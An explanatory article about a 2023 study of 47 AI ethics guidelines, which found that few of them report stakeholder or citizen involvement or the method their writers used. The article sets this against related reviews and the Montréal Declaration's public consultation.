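# "Artificial intelligence ethics has a black box problem": the study by Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues of who writes AI ethics guidelines, and how

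## What is the "black box problem" in AI ethics?

AI ethics deals with how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. Since about 2016, governments, companies, universities and campaign groups have set out much of it in guidelines, which are published documents, usually without legal force, on how organisations should develop or use AI. The people who write these guidelines usually ask AI developers to be transparent, but are much less transparent about their own work. Bélisle-Pipon, Monteferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence ethics has a black box problem*, examined 47 guidelines. They found that fewer than four in ten included any mention of consulting outsiders, and fewer still included an explanation of how the writers arrived at their principles. They argue that the process of writing guidelines is like a black box, because people can see what comes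 out of it but not how it works.

### Opaque models and opaque guidelines

In most debates about AI, the black box is a model, the program that results from training on data. A hospital's model might mark a scan as probably cancerous, but neither the doctor nor the engineers who trained the model can readily say what in the image led to that result. Wadden (2021), in *Defining the undefinable*, calls this a long-standing talking point and a source of tension between the ethicists, programmers and clinicians who work on AI for healthcare, and says that people often leave the term "black box" vague or assume that everyone means the same thing by it.

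Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues use "black box" differently, to describe the opaque process by which AI ethics guidelines are written. For example, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) lists Microsoft's AI principles as a 75-word document that covers six ethical aspects and names no authors. A reader can see that fairness, privacy and accountability are on the list, but not who proposed them, which other principles the drafters considered and dropped, or whether anyone outside Microsoft read a draft. Microsoft may have described the drafting elsewhere, and Hagendorff was only recording who had signed each document, so the missing names are a sign of an opaque process but not proof of one.

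The Montréal Declaration, which the Université de Montréal issued in 2018, was developed very differently. Its organisers built it through extensive public consultation and revised it along the way, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020). The institute took part in that process, so it is not a disinterested source, but others can at least examine the consultation.

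The two kinds of opacity have different causes. A trained model is hard to explain because nobody wrote down its reasons, which are spread across a very large number of learned values. With a guideline, somebody knows who sat on the committee, which drafts circulated and who objected to what, and the organisation could publish all this in a page or two. The analogy in the paper's title is therefore loose, but the difference reflects worse on the guideline writers, since they could disclose this information whenever they liked.

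### What a guideline is, and why so many appeared

The word "guideline" covers many kinds of text. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) include recommendations, policy frameworks, codes of conduct, practical guides and plain lists of principles. The documents that Hagendorff compared ranged from Microsoft's, at 75 words, to *Ethically Aligned Design* by the engineers' association IEEE, at more than 108,000.

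Nearly all of them lack legal force. Corrêa and colleagues classified 98% of their 200 documents as non-binding guidance. This is one reason why how they are written matters. People have to obey a statute whatever they think of its drafters, but their only reasons to follow a voluntary guideline are its arguments and the standing of the people behind it. A reader who can check neither can judge the guideline only by the name of the organisation that issued it.

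*Stakeholder engagement* means that people from outside the organisation writing a guideline, such as academics, firms, patient groups or trade unions, help to develop it. *Citizen involvement* is the narrower case in which some of these people are members of the general public. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues apply the first definition strictly. If an alliance leaves the drafting to its own internal committee, they record no stakeholder engagement, however many organisations the alliance includes.

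Most of the guidelines were published within a few years of each other. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that 88% of the 84 documents they collected came out after 2016. Corrêa and colleagues later made a larger collection, in which 129 of the 200 documents appeared between 2017 and 2019, and 61 in 2018 alone. They call this the "AI ethics boom" and suggest several events that may have set it off. In 2016 journalists examined COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and reported that black people were almost twice as likely as white people to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person, and news broke that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. AI research also received a lot of money over the same period, and AI ethics, as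 a small part of that research, probably got a share.

Governments responded to public worry by appointing expert committees to draft documents on AI. Jobin and colleagues mention those of the European Commission, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that advises on economic policy), Singapore and the British House of Lords. Companies such as Google and SAP published their own principles in 2018.

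The organisations also had less obvious reasons. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, studied 88 documents, 50 of them from public bodies, 20 from companies and 18 from non-governmental organisations, and sorted the likely motives into three pairs:

- **Goals.** An organisation may want to benefit society, or to gain an economic or political advantage.
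- **Audience.** It may want to change its own practice, or to influence the world outside, for instance by adopting voluntary standards so that legislators do not impose stricter ones.
- **Signals.** It may want to look responsible, or to look like a leader.

These motives can combine, and an organisation that wants to look responsible may also be responsible. Some of the documents openly state a wish to lead. Mexico's national strategy expresses pride in being the first in Latin America "to join this elite club", and India's notes that the United States, Britain, France, Japan and China have already published theirs. The motive of heading off regulation is harder to document, but Hagendorff has little doubt that the AI industry's guidelines serve to suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and specific laws are unnecessary.

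Schiff and colleagues admit that they had no systematic way to infer an organisation's motives from its text. Principles look much the same whether an organisation hoped to change its conduct or to avoid a law. A record of the drafting would help. If a company can show that it gave its critics a draft and changed it in response, readers have some reason to take the principles seriously.

### What earlier reviews compared

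Researchers soon began to collect and compare the guidelines, but most studied their content. Jobin and colleagues asked whether guidelines around the world were converging on common principles. They mentioned in passing that the composition of the groups behind the guidelines was of interest, but focused on what the guidelines said. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Although many guidelines used the same words, they differed a lot on what those words meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice.

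The study's findings on transparency bear on the black box problem. Many of the guidelines call on developers and users of AI to disclose more about their source code, their use of data, the limits of their systems, and who is responsible for them. A few link transparency to participation and democratic principles. The guideline writers thus had a fairly full idea of how to open a process to outside scrutiny, but they applied it to other people's processes rather than their own.

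Hagendorff worked with a smaller set, 21 guidelines in his 2019 preprint and 22 in the version published the next year. He tabulated which issues each one covered and which it left out. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in about 80% of them, and he observed that engineers can offer technical fixes for these issues. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center mapped 36 documents in 2020 and found eight recurring themes, one of which, fairness and non-discrimination, appeared in every document. Corrêa and colleagues, also looking for consensus, reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries in 2023 and distinguished 17 principles.

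Some of these researchers came across the question of authorship while studying the gender of guideline authors. Hagendorff wanted to know the proportion of women among the authors, but could not calculate it for 9 of his 21 guidelines because they did not name any authors. Corrêa and colleagues tried a similar count and had to exclude 132 of their 200 documents (66%) for the same reason. Neither Hagendorff nor Corrêa's team went on to ask how the anonymous authors had reached their conclusions.

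One important exception predates the paper by Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues, who do not cite it. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues scored 112 documents for participation. A "closed" document came from a single organisation or a small committee. A "semi-open" one came from several organisations or a modest number of people, perhaps with some expert testimony. A "participatory" one had many people or organisations writing or advising on it, possibly through workshops or public comment. About three-quarters of the company documents were closed, whereas about half of those from public bodies were participatory.

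Schiff and colleagues had already looked at how organisations write guidelines, but their participation score does not separate the general public from experts. A document could reach the top category through a long series of conferences for specialists. They also did not record whether a document explained its *normative methodology*, the procedure used to arrive at its principles or recommendations. A committee might consult five hundred people without explaining how it turned their opinions into seven principles. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues looked for both public participation and an explanation of the normative methodology.

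### The authors and the scope of their study

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who designed the study and wrote the first draft, is a bioethicist and an assistant professor in health ethics at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia. Before turning to bioethics, he earned a physics degree and worked for six years at the drug company Pfizer, according to his university staff page. As a doctoral student he took Québec's health ministry and the drug maker GSK before the province's access to information commission, and in 2018 he won a decision on the transparency of vaccine purchasing agreements. The paper's references partly reflect this background. They include a 2013 article by Arnold and Oakley on the drug industry's voluntary advertising principles as a way of blocking regulation.

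Erica Monteferrante read all the guidelines alongside him. Marie-Christine Roy and Vincent Couture helped settle cases where the two readings differed, and both had already written with Bélisle-Pipon about how health systems should assess AI. Couture is an associate professor of nursing sciences at Université Laval and teaches bioethics and qualitative research methods, according to UQO's *Vincent Couture*. His research interests in AI include guideline development and citizens' views, according to Obvia's *Vincent Couture*, a profile from a research observatory on the social effects of AI. He and Bélisle-Pipon later asked a panel of citizens and experts about AI in population health, a project that RRSPQ's *Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Population Health and the Public's Role* summarises. Both have a standing interest in public participation, consistent with their paper's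 closing call for more of it.

A Partnership Engage Grant from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC) paid for the work. *AI & Society* printed the paper in August 2023, but the authors and some later writers cite it as 2022.

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues studied only documents. They did not observe company ethics boards or interview ethicists or the committees that drafted the guidelines, and their ethics declaration states that the research involved no human participants. An organisation that consulted widely but left this out of its guideline may therefore have ended up in the same category as one that consulted nobody. Schiff and colleagues also relied on the text of the documents in their review of 112. They conceded that they might have missed some consultations, but argued that how an organisation describes the making of its guideline is important in its own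 right. This is a good defence of a claim about transparency, because readers cannot use an unreported consultation to judge a guideline, but it does not support a claim about how many organisations actually consulted anyone.

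## How did the authors study 47 guidelines, and what did they find?

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues used *content analysis* to check the guidelines for stakeholder engagement and a stated normative methodology. In content analysis, researchers read a set of documents and record the same features of each under fixed categories, so that they can count and compare them.

### Which guidelines they chose

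Most of the sample came from the 36 documents in the Harvard review by Fjeld and colleagues. Two of these contain the same principles, because ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, adopted the principles of the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI in their own statement. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues counted the two as one item and used only the OECD text. This makes sense in a study of how organisations write guidelines, because counting both would have given one drafting process double weight.

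If they kept everything else from the Harvard set, it supplied 35 of their 47 guidelines, and the other 12 came from elsewhere. Their reference list includes two catalogues that could be the source of those 12. One is an online toolbox from the consultancy AI Ethics Lab, which lets users sort about 100 sets of principles by country, date and type of publisher (Usta, Al-Qutub and colleagues, 2020, *Dynamics Guide*). The other is AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, which lists documents with similar labels. The authors may also have found some of the 12 on their own.

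The authors describe the 47 guidelines as a sample of the "major documents", and they did not choose them at random. The sample was about half the size of the total number of guidelines known in early 2020, according to the toolbox's count. Organisations that produce major guidelines tend to have more money and staff than those that produce obscure ones, so they can consult people more easily. The share of guidelines with outside involvement may therefore be lower across the whole field than in this sample.

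The paper is easy to confuse with another review from the same period. *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, De los Ríos and Walters, 2022) also examined 47 AI ethics guidelines, but it looked at how far they address business decisions at companies that make AI, not how organisations write guidelines. In a summary of that work, Attard-Frost (2022) gives hiring, marketing, sales and investment as examples of these decisions, and argues that most guidelines concentrate on the technical parts of a system instead.

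### How they sorted and read them

The authors adopted Fjeld's five kinds of *authoring body*, the organisation that issued a guideline. These are governments, the private sector, inter-governmental organisations such as the OECD, civil society, and multi-stakeholder groups, which bring together members of different kinds. Some organisations are hard to place. For example, AlgorithmWatch lists the Beijing AI Principles as a government document, although they came from a research academy. Schiff and colleagues, who reviewed 112 documents, found that narrow categories such as trade unions and professional associations made their sorting less reliable, so they used three broad ones.

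The two readers, Monteferrante and Bélisle-Pipon, were likely to disagree in places, because organisations often describe their procedures vaguely. If a company writes that it developed its principles "in dialogue with our partners", one reader might count this as stakeholder engagement, while the other might suspect that the partners are the company's own subsidiaries.

Multi-stakeholder groups were harder to classify. The authors' rule on internal committees requires them to record such a group as having engaged no stakeholders, which they admit in a note may look like a contradiction. If twenty companies and charities form an alliance and six of their employees write its principles, a hospital patient or warehouse worker affected by AI has no more say than if a single company had written them.

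The rule is strict, and one could reasonably object that a charity in the alliance may represent exactly those patients or workers and may have argued for them in the committee. But the members chose one another, and a rule that counted membership alone would have marked every alliance as open, whatever it did.

The authors also graded how complete each guideline's guidance was. Hagendorff had used a three-level scale ("yes", "yes, but very few" and "none") to record whether guidelines deal with technical implementation. The authors considered these levels rather undefined and wanted a finer scale. They report results on how comprehensive the guidelines are and how applicable, meaning how readily someone could act on them.

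Applicability is difficult to grade. Schiff and colleagues considered recording practical features, such as whether an organisation proposed any monitoring of its principles, but gave up because the documents covered them too rarely and too vaguely. A grade for applicability depends heavily on how a team defines its levels, so a finding based on such grades warrants more caution than a count of guidelines that mention a consultation.

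### What they found

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues state their main results as percentages. In a sample of 47, only one whole number fits each of them.

| What the guideline includes | Share | Number out of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of stakeholder engagement | 38% | 18 |
| Citizen involvement | 9% | 4 |
| An explanation of the normative methodology | 15% | 7 |

Two of these figures need interpretation. The authors write in their abstract that most guidelines do not report a methodology, and put "15%" in brackets. This must be the share that did report one, since 15% is not "most". The 9% must refer to all 47 guidelines rather than to the 18 with stakeholder engagement, because one guideline out of 18 is 6% and two are 11%.

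About 29 guidelines show no sign of outside involvement, and about 40 don't describe how their writers arrived at the principles. Between 22 and 29 of the 47 lack both, depending on how many of the seven guidelines with a stated methodology also had stakeholder engagement.

Only about four of the 18 guidelines with stakeholder engagement involved citizens, and the rest relied on experts, companies or other organised groups. Yet most of the 47 guidelines present people and the common good as central to their purpose. Many questions in AI ethics, such as how much privacy to give up for a better medical service, depend on what people value, and experts have no special knowledge of that. This differs from designing a safe bridge, where an engineer can serve people without asking them.

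The authors also found that private companies were the least likely to engage stakeholders. Guidelines developed with stakeholder engagement were more comprehensive and easier to apply.

They considered whether the pandemic had made 2020 an unusual year, and gave two reasons to doubt it. Organisations can consult people online, as a Montréal group did that year in its *Open Dialogue on AI Ethics*, and the pandemic raised many new questions for guidelines to address, such as the use of AI in contact tracing.

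These percentages come from only 47 guidelines, so reclassifying one guideline would change a percentage by about two points. Citizen involvement, for example, would go from 9% to 6% or 11%. If the 47 were a random sample from a much larger number of guidelines, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 26% to 53% for stakeholder engagement and 3% to 20% for citizen involvement. The authors did not choose them at random, so these ranges may be too narrow for guidelines in general. Still, even 20% would mean that organisations seldom involve the public, so that conclusion does not depend on a few doubtful cases.

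The ranking of authoring bodies is less reliable. The 47 guidelines come from five kinds of organisation, an average of fewer than ten each, so two or three documents could change the order.

### Reporting a consultation and holding one

At least 18 organisations consulted someone, assuming that all those that described a consultation really held one. The true number could be much higher, because the study could not detect unreported consultations.

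Organisations can also exaggerate, for example by describing a workshop with a few friendly academics as stakeholder engagement. The share of guidelines that involved any consultation could therefore be higher than 38%, while the share that involved serious consultation could be lower.

Some organisations may also be more likely than others to leave consultations unreported. Governments often have to publish records of their consultations, while companies rarely have to and may prefer to keep outside advice confidential. This difference in reporting could explain part of the gap between companies and other authors. It seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, however, because a company that wants credit for consulting people has good reason to mention it.

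The finding on methodology is much safer, because readers can't tell how a guideline was produced whether its writers had no method or had one and didn't publish it. The 15% is therefore stronger evidence for the black box argument than the 38%, although it is less prominent in the abstract.

Even a well-documented consultation may not affect the result. *Missing Persons*, a study of national AI strategies, covers 68 countries and the European Union. By October 2022, 43 of them had a strategy, and 18 of those (about 42%) had tried to engage their citizens in developing it. That is far above the 9% of guidelines with citizen involvement, but the two figures measure different things. A national strategy is a larger undertaking than a list of principles, and some of the 18 attempts may have reached few people. The researchers also looked for governments that had invited comments, reviewed them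 and changed their strategy in collaboration with the public, but found none.

### A larger study with similar results

Schiff and colleagues provide the best check on these findings, because they had already measured participation in a larger sample. They began with 224 candidates and kept 112 documents from 25 countries, all available in English and published between January 2016 and July 2019. They left out documents on technology ethics in general or on a single use of AI, such as self-driving cars.

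Daniel Schiff read every document, and the other three team members took turns as second reader. The two readers scored each document separately and then met to compare scores, which took more than 40 hours in total. In their own summary of the study, Schiff and colleagues say the documents ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues scored each document as closed, semi-open or participatory, and checked it for 25 ethical topics, such as privacy, inequality and misinformation. A topic scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if the writers mentioned it in passing and 2 if they discussed it properly. The results for companies' documents differed sharply from those for everyone else's.

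| | Public bodies | Non-governmental organisations | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |
| Semi-open or participatory | about three-quarters | similar to public bodies | under a quarter |
| Average number of topics, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score per topic, from 0 to 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Detailed discussion of a law | more than half | about one in three | about one in five |

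Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues were thus not alone in finding that private firms consult least. Schiff and colleagues add that many company documents call for diverse and public participation in AI, though the companies do not seem to have practised this when writing them. They cite the accounting firm KPMG and the Finnish consultancy Futurice as examples of companies that made such calls.

Overall participation looks higher in the study by Schiff's team. If the non-governmental organisations matched the public bodies exactly, about 70 of its 112 documents, or a little over 60%, would count as at least semi-open, compared with the 38% that Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues found. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, because Schiff's team scored a document as semi-open if several organisations wrote it together. The imaginary alliance of twenty companies and charities would therefore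 count as semi-open, but under Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues' stricter rule it would have engaged nobody. Anyone who quotes either percentage should also give its definition.

The agreement about companies is more convincing because the two teams used different definitions. But their findings are not fully independent, because they studied guidelines from much the same years, and probably many of the same well-known ones. Both teams also relied on the documents alone, so they would miss any consultations that companies held but did not report.

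### Does consultation make a guideline better?

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues found that guidelines developed with stakeholder engagement were more comprehensive and easier to apply. One explanation is that consultation improved them. A trade union is likely to raise job losses, and a patient group may ask who is liable when a diagnosis is wrong. A committee of engineers might not have considered either issue. People who must use a guideline can also point out passages that are too vague to follow.

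The results of Schiff and colleagues fit this explanation. Documents with less participation covered fewer topics and had lower average scores. When the team left out topics that a document did not mention, the three sectors scored about the same, between 1.5 and 1.63. Companies discussed the topics they chose about as fully as the other sectors did, but they covered fewer topics, and outsiders could have suggested others.

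But the same pattern could appear if consultation had no effect. In a hypothetical set of 20 guidelines, ten from companies might each cover 12 topics and ten from governments might each cover 16, whether or not the writers consulted anyone. If two of the companies and seven of the governments held consultations, the nine guidelines with consultation would average about 15 topics and the other eleven about 13. A researcher who compared only these averages could wrongly conclude that consultation added about two topics.

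Companies may write narrower guidelines because, as Schiff and colleagues suggest, many see themselves as responsible for their customers and products, and regard unemployment or inequality as a matter for governments. A company with this view might consult a trade union and still leave the union's concerns about jobs out of its guidelines.

Budget could also explain part of the link, because an organisation that can pay for a year of public meetings can usually also pay staff to write detailed guidance. Length affects both sides of the comparison too, since a one-page guideline may not have room to cover many topics or describe the consultation. Short guidelines could then look narrow and seem to have been written without consultation, even if their writers had consulted as many people as anyone else.

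Schiff's team reduced this problem somewhat by not marking documents down for brevity. One clear sentence on privacy was enough to earn a short code the full score of 2. But a short code has room for fewer such sentences, and the company documents were on average about a third as long as the others. The team tested the link between participation and range of topics with simple regressions, which consider one factor at a time and so do not separate participation from sector or length. They call the findings inconclusive about cause.

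A fairer test would compare guidelines of similar length from the same kind of organisation, some with consultation and some without. The existing samples are too small for this. Among Schiff's 112 documents, at most six company documents were semi-open or participatory, and probably fewer of the companies behind the 47 guidelines consulted anyone. Researchers could instead compare a guideline's drafts from before and after a consultation to see what the participants changed, but only where the organisation has published its drafts.

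## What do the authors want changed, and would it work?

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues want organisations to disclose how they develop their guidelines and to engage diverse, independent and trustworthy stakeholders, including citizens, in the process. Disclosure would take little effort, but engagement takes more and helps only if the writers are willing to change the guidelines in response.

### Disclosure and engagement

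An organisation can disclose how it wrote its AI principles without engaging anyone else, or engage people without disclosing that it did. A bank might state openly that four of its lawyers wrote its principles in two weeks and asked nobody else. A charity might listen to hundreds of people for a year and then publish a page of principles that doesn't mention them.

For readers to trust its engagement with stakeholders, an organisation has to disclose who they were, how it chose them and whether it paid them. Otherwise, nobody outside can check whether they were independent. The organisation also has to explain what it did with their answers.

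### Why ask the public?

The argument for involving citizens runs roughly as follows:

1. Most guideline writers present people and the common good as central to their purpose.
2. What is good for people depends partly on what they value, and they disagree about that.
3. Writers therefore need to find out what people value, but few of them involved citizens.
4. Writers who want to serve the common good should let the public help to frame their guidelines.

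The study supports the argument's assumptions about the writers' stated purpose and about how few of them involved citizens. The argument also assumes that the common good depends on people's values, but this is a philosophical claim that counting documents can't establish.

One could accept that claim and still reject the conclusion, because a company could learn what people value from an opinion poll without giving anyone a part in the writing. In *Démarche et méthodologie* (2018), Dilhac and Abrassart reply to a similar point about the Montréal Declaration, whose public consultation they directed. They argue that a poll collects people's immediate preferences, such as whether they would rather have a human or a robot operate on them. In a workshop, people have to give reasons for their views and recommend policies or laws.

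People may argue for engagement because they expect it to produce better guidelines, or because they think people have a right to a say in rules that affect them, even if their contributions don't improve the rules. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) lists similar motives for involving people in the design of AI systems, including learning from participants, making the procedure fair, and giving power to people who have little.

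Only the argument about quality depends on the study's data. The authors found a link between engagement and better guidelines, but it may not be causal. If a better study found that engagement had no effect, this argument would fail, but the argument about rights would be unaffected.

Engagement can also improve a product without benefiting the people who take part. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American companies adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 80s. They involved users to raise quality and save time and money. Consumers got somewhat better products, but the companies had no need to benefit the participants and were very unlikely to give them any power.

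The argument about rights also has a weakness. A voluntary guideline binds nobody, so a company might say that outsiders have no more right to help write its AI principles than its holiday policy. This is fairly convincing for a code that governs only the company's staff, but much less so if the company offers the code to legislators as a reason not to pass a law, because the code then affects everyone the law would have protected.

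### How Montréal wrote its declaration

The Montréal Declaration is a good example of both remedies. Its organisers published a long account of their method in 2018, for a reason close to the black box argument. Dilhac and Abrassart write that, having committed to making AI more transparent, they also committed to being more transparent about their own process.

A committee of nine people, five of them from the Université de Montréal, wrote a preliminary version with seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The organisers presented it in November 2017 and kept it simple so that the public could interpret it and add to it. Between February and October 2018, they held about 15 workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested groups. Other people answered an online questionnaire or sent written submissions.

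Many of the workshops were three-hour meetings in public libraries, open to anyone. After a short introduction to AI and its ethics, a facilitator led each table of six to ten people through a story set in 2025. In one, a robot looks after an 80-year-old woman at home and reports on her health to her family. Participants discussed the ethical problems for an hour and then wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper from 2020 announcing a measure that Québec had taken. At full-day workshops in Montréal and Québec City, participants spent the morning on the problems and the afternoon on recommendations.

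The organisers describe two tables in detail. At one, eight citizens discussed a Montréal in which self-driving cars have their own fenced-off lanes and cyclists protest at losing the street. They wrote their concerns on sticky notes, voted with coloured dots, and chose the concerns that hackers might attack the traffic system, that poorer districts might get worse service, and that people would lose the freedom to move around spontaneously and untracked. On their front page, they announced that public libraries would teach people about self-driving vehicles and how to join a city committee that could make decisions about the vehicles. Dilhac and Abrassart point out that public debate on these cars usually focuses much more on safety, liability and privacy than on fairness between districts.

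The final declaration has ten principles. Under justice, participants had raised concerns about both discrimination and the unequal sharing of AI's benefits, and the final list includes principles of inclusion and equity. Worries about the reliability of AI systems led to a principle of prudence, and worries about energy and materials led to one of environmental sustainability.

Other changes are harder to trace. The workshop results also pointed to a principle of explainability, meaning that people should be able to understand and challenge an algorithm's decision, and the table on self-driving cars added security to the organisers' list. Neither appears by name among the ten principles, though the writers may have covered both under others. Solidarity is one of the ten, but the organisers' summary does not include it among the new principles drawn from the workshops.

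Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge this gap. They write that the declaration is not simply a record of what people said in the workshops, and that there is no ready-made formula for choosing principles. Committees of experts analysed the results and developed the recommendations. The organisers disclosed much more than most guideline writers do, but readers can only partly follow the judgements behind the choice of the final ten principles.

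Even so, readers can check more than they could with a bare list of principles. They can see who wrote the first version, which stories the participants discussed and which concerns led to several of the changes. They can also look for groups that were underrepresented. The organisers give the sex of only 227 participants, fewer than half of the total, and report that a large majority had post-secondary education and were aged 19 to 34. Someone worried about how AI will affect older people or those who left school early therefore has a specific reason to doubt the result.

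The organisers also printed the names of participants who agreed to be named. One is Erica Monteferrante, and the black box paper has an author with the same name. If they are the same person, her attending a workshop hardly compromises the study, but readers can discover the connection only because the organisers published the list.

### How much say should citizens have?

Citizen involvement can mean commenting on a draft or voting on it, and these give people very different amounts of power. In *Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Population Health*, Couture (2023) reports a survey he carried out with Bélisle-Pipon and others on how far citizens should take part in governing AI. A panel of 11 citizens and 10 experts answered online, in French, in March and April 2022. All but one agreed to some extent that citizens must be involved in governing AI used for population health,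 and the other was neutral.

The panel also compared the importance of citizens' views with those of four other groups.

| Compared with | Citizens' views more important | Equally important | Less important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians and public decision-makers | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| AI developers | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Ethicists and lawyers | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Population health specialists | 0 | 13 | 8 |

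"Equally important" was the most common answer in every row, so the panel gave little support either to letting experts decide alone or to putting citizens above specialists. Because the counts combine citizens and experts, all eight people who ranked ethicists and lawyers higher could have been experts.

From the written answers, Couture's team identified four levels of involvement:

- **Information.** Citizens learn how organisations use and govern AI.
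- **Consultation.** They give their views, for example in focus groups or on ethics committees.
- **Decision-making.** They help to decide on policy, public investment or the use of citizens' data.
- **Design.** They take part in the research and development of AI systems.

Disclosing how guidelines are made would, on its own, give citizens information. The Montréal workshops were mostly consultation, because participants shaped the text but did not decide the final version.

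The survey's four levels are more useful than its percentages, because a panel of 21 people shows very little about what the public thinks. One person changing their mind would move a result by almost five percentage points. Seventeen had university degrees, and eight of those had completed a doctorate or gone further. Couture's team recruited the panel through social media and academic mailing lists, which mainly reach people already interested in the subject. The team acknowledge that such a panel was likely to favour citizen involvement and that the numbers cannot be generalised.

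### Consultation for show

Organisations can also consult people without intending to listen. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing" in the design of AI systems. They distinguish three forms of participation. In participation as work, people label images or produce data that improve a system, often without being paid or even knowing they are doing it. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views in short, separate projects. Participation as justice involves lasting partnerships that benefit both sides.

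In their example from city planning, some cities require developers to hold public workshops before they can get a permit, but the workshops can be just for show, with the experts ignoring what people tell them. If governments or funders began to require stakeholder engagement for AI guidelines, a company could similarly meet the requirement by holding one afternoon workshop and then publishing the text it had already written.

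Disclosure would partly address this problem. If an organisation has to publish its draft, the comments it received and its reasons for rejecting some of them, readers can see whether the consultation changed anything. Sloane and colleagues themselves recommend documenting consultations and building a searchable database of failures in design and participation. An organisation could still invite only people who agree with it, but publishing a list of participants would make this easier to notice.

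Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can go much further than consultation. They argue that a business that needs to sell the same product everywhere has little room for slow partnerships with particular communities, so a just design process in a company is almost a contradiction. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) repeats the concern that companies may take over participatory work for their own ends. But Sloane and colleagues are writing about products, and it is easier to share decisions about a guideline. A company could let outsiders vote on its principles without revealing its source code or delaying a launch. It is less clear whether the company would then follow principles that cost it money.

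### Do people know enough?

Some critics doubt that ordinary people understand AI well enough to help govern it, or fear that a demagogue could play on their prejudices. Dilhac and Abrassart take both objections seriously and set four conditions for a good discussion. The group should be diverse, its members should get reliable information beforehand, there should be some way to counter their biases, and the organisers should repeat the discussion with many small groups. Experts explain the technology and point out faulty arguments, but do not decide for the others. They also take part as citizens, partly because they have biases too, such as overconfidence about the future of their field.

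Dilhac and Abrassart also appeal to a result by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician. It applies when a question has a right answer, people judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three people is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

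People in a workshop talk to each other, so they do not judge independently. Dilhac and Abrassart admit this, but argue that a well-run discussion makes each person more likely to be right. A bigger problem for the appeal to Condorcet is that many questions in AI ethics are, as they stress, choices between values, and these may have no single right answer. But this also weakens the objection that ordinary people know too little.

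Ordinary people also know things that experts do not. Rasky (2022), in *Workshopping AI*, examined forums on AI and society that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research held between 2018 and 2020. The institute called them inclusive and diverse, but by Rasky's account it invited only experts, "thought leaders" and "community leaders". Rasky argues that this left out the people who suffer most of AI's social harms and who know from experience how it affects them. He relied on the institute's publications, which give few details about the participants.

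Lay people still need the facts about a system before they can judge it, and often only its maker has them. *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy* therefore proposes making AI companies responsible for helping experts and non-experts reach well-informed judgements about opaque systems. Public discussion would then depend partly on the companies being discussed, which is another reason to include independent experts.

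### Cost, and what happens afterwards

A consultation like Montréal's is expensive. The organisers list 38 people on the team that ran the workshops, in addition to managers, researchers and outside experts. A small charity with a two-page code could not do the same, and a rule requiring such a consultation might leave guideline writing to governments and large companies.

Smaller exercises can still be useful. Two philosophy students ran some of the Montréal discussions as two-hour sessions with very short stories. At a Haitian community centre, secondary school pupils and local retirees discussed a story about a smart refrigerator. They talked about cooking as a way of showing affection, which had not come up when other groups discussed the same story. Organisers can also meet people online. *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2021) describes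 how an international citizen consultation for UNESCO did this. But two contributors to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* argue that online platforms can attract many participants without giving them real influence, unless the institution behind the platform commits to acting on the results.

Even a guideline that is written openly and is easy to apply can go unused. Dilhac and Abrassart concede that people often forget reports like theirs as soon as they come out. They wanted politicians and regulators to take up the recommendations, and a permanent institution to continue the work. The workshop participants did not want to rely on voluntary principles either. Every table's three priorities included new legal provisions, along with training for everyone and independent bodies to oversee AI.

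## How was the paper received, and does its finding still hold?

Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal of the paper or repeated its count on newer guidelines. Two later reviews of guidelines for medical AI found similar weaknesses, so the finding probably still holds in that field. For AI ethics guidelines in general, the newer evidence is indirect. Studies of government consultations and product development suggest that the public has little influence there either, but they do not show how organisations now write their guidelines. A new count would be feasible, since Corrêa and colleagues released 200 documents as an open database.

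### Who has used the paper

The clearest use of the paper is in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* (Bélisle-Pipon and Victor, 2024), which shares its first author. It cites the paper at four points, to support claims that guideline writers leave out minority groups and civil society, that established companies steer the rules on AI, that frontline workers and affected communities have too little say, and that oversight needs transparency. It does not repeat the paper's percentages, and some of these claims go beyond what those percentages could support. A count of guidelines that mention outside involvement can show that few do, but not which companies influenced the drafting or whether the people who had no say belonged to minorities.

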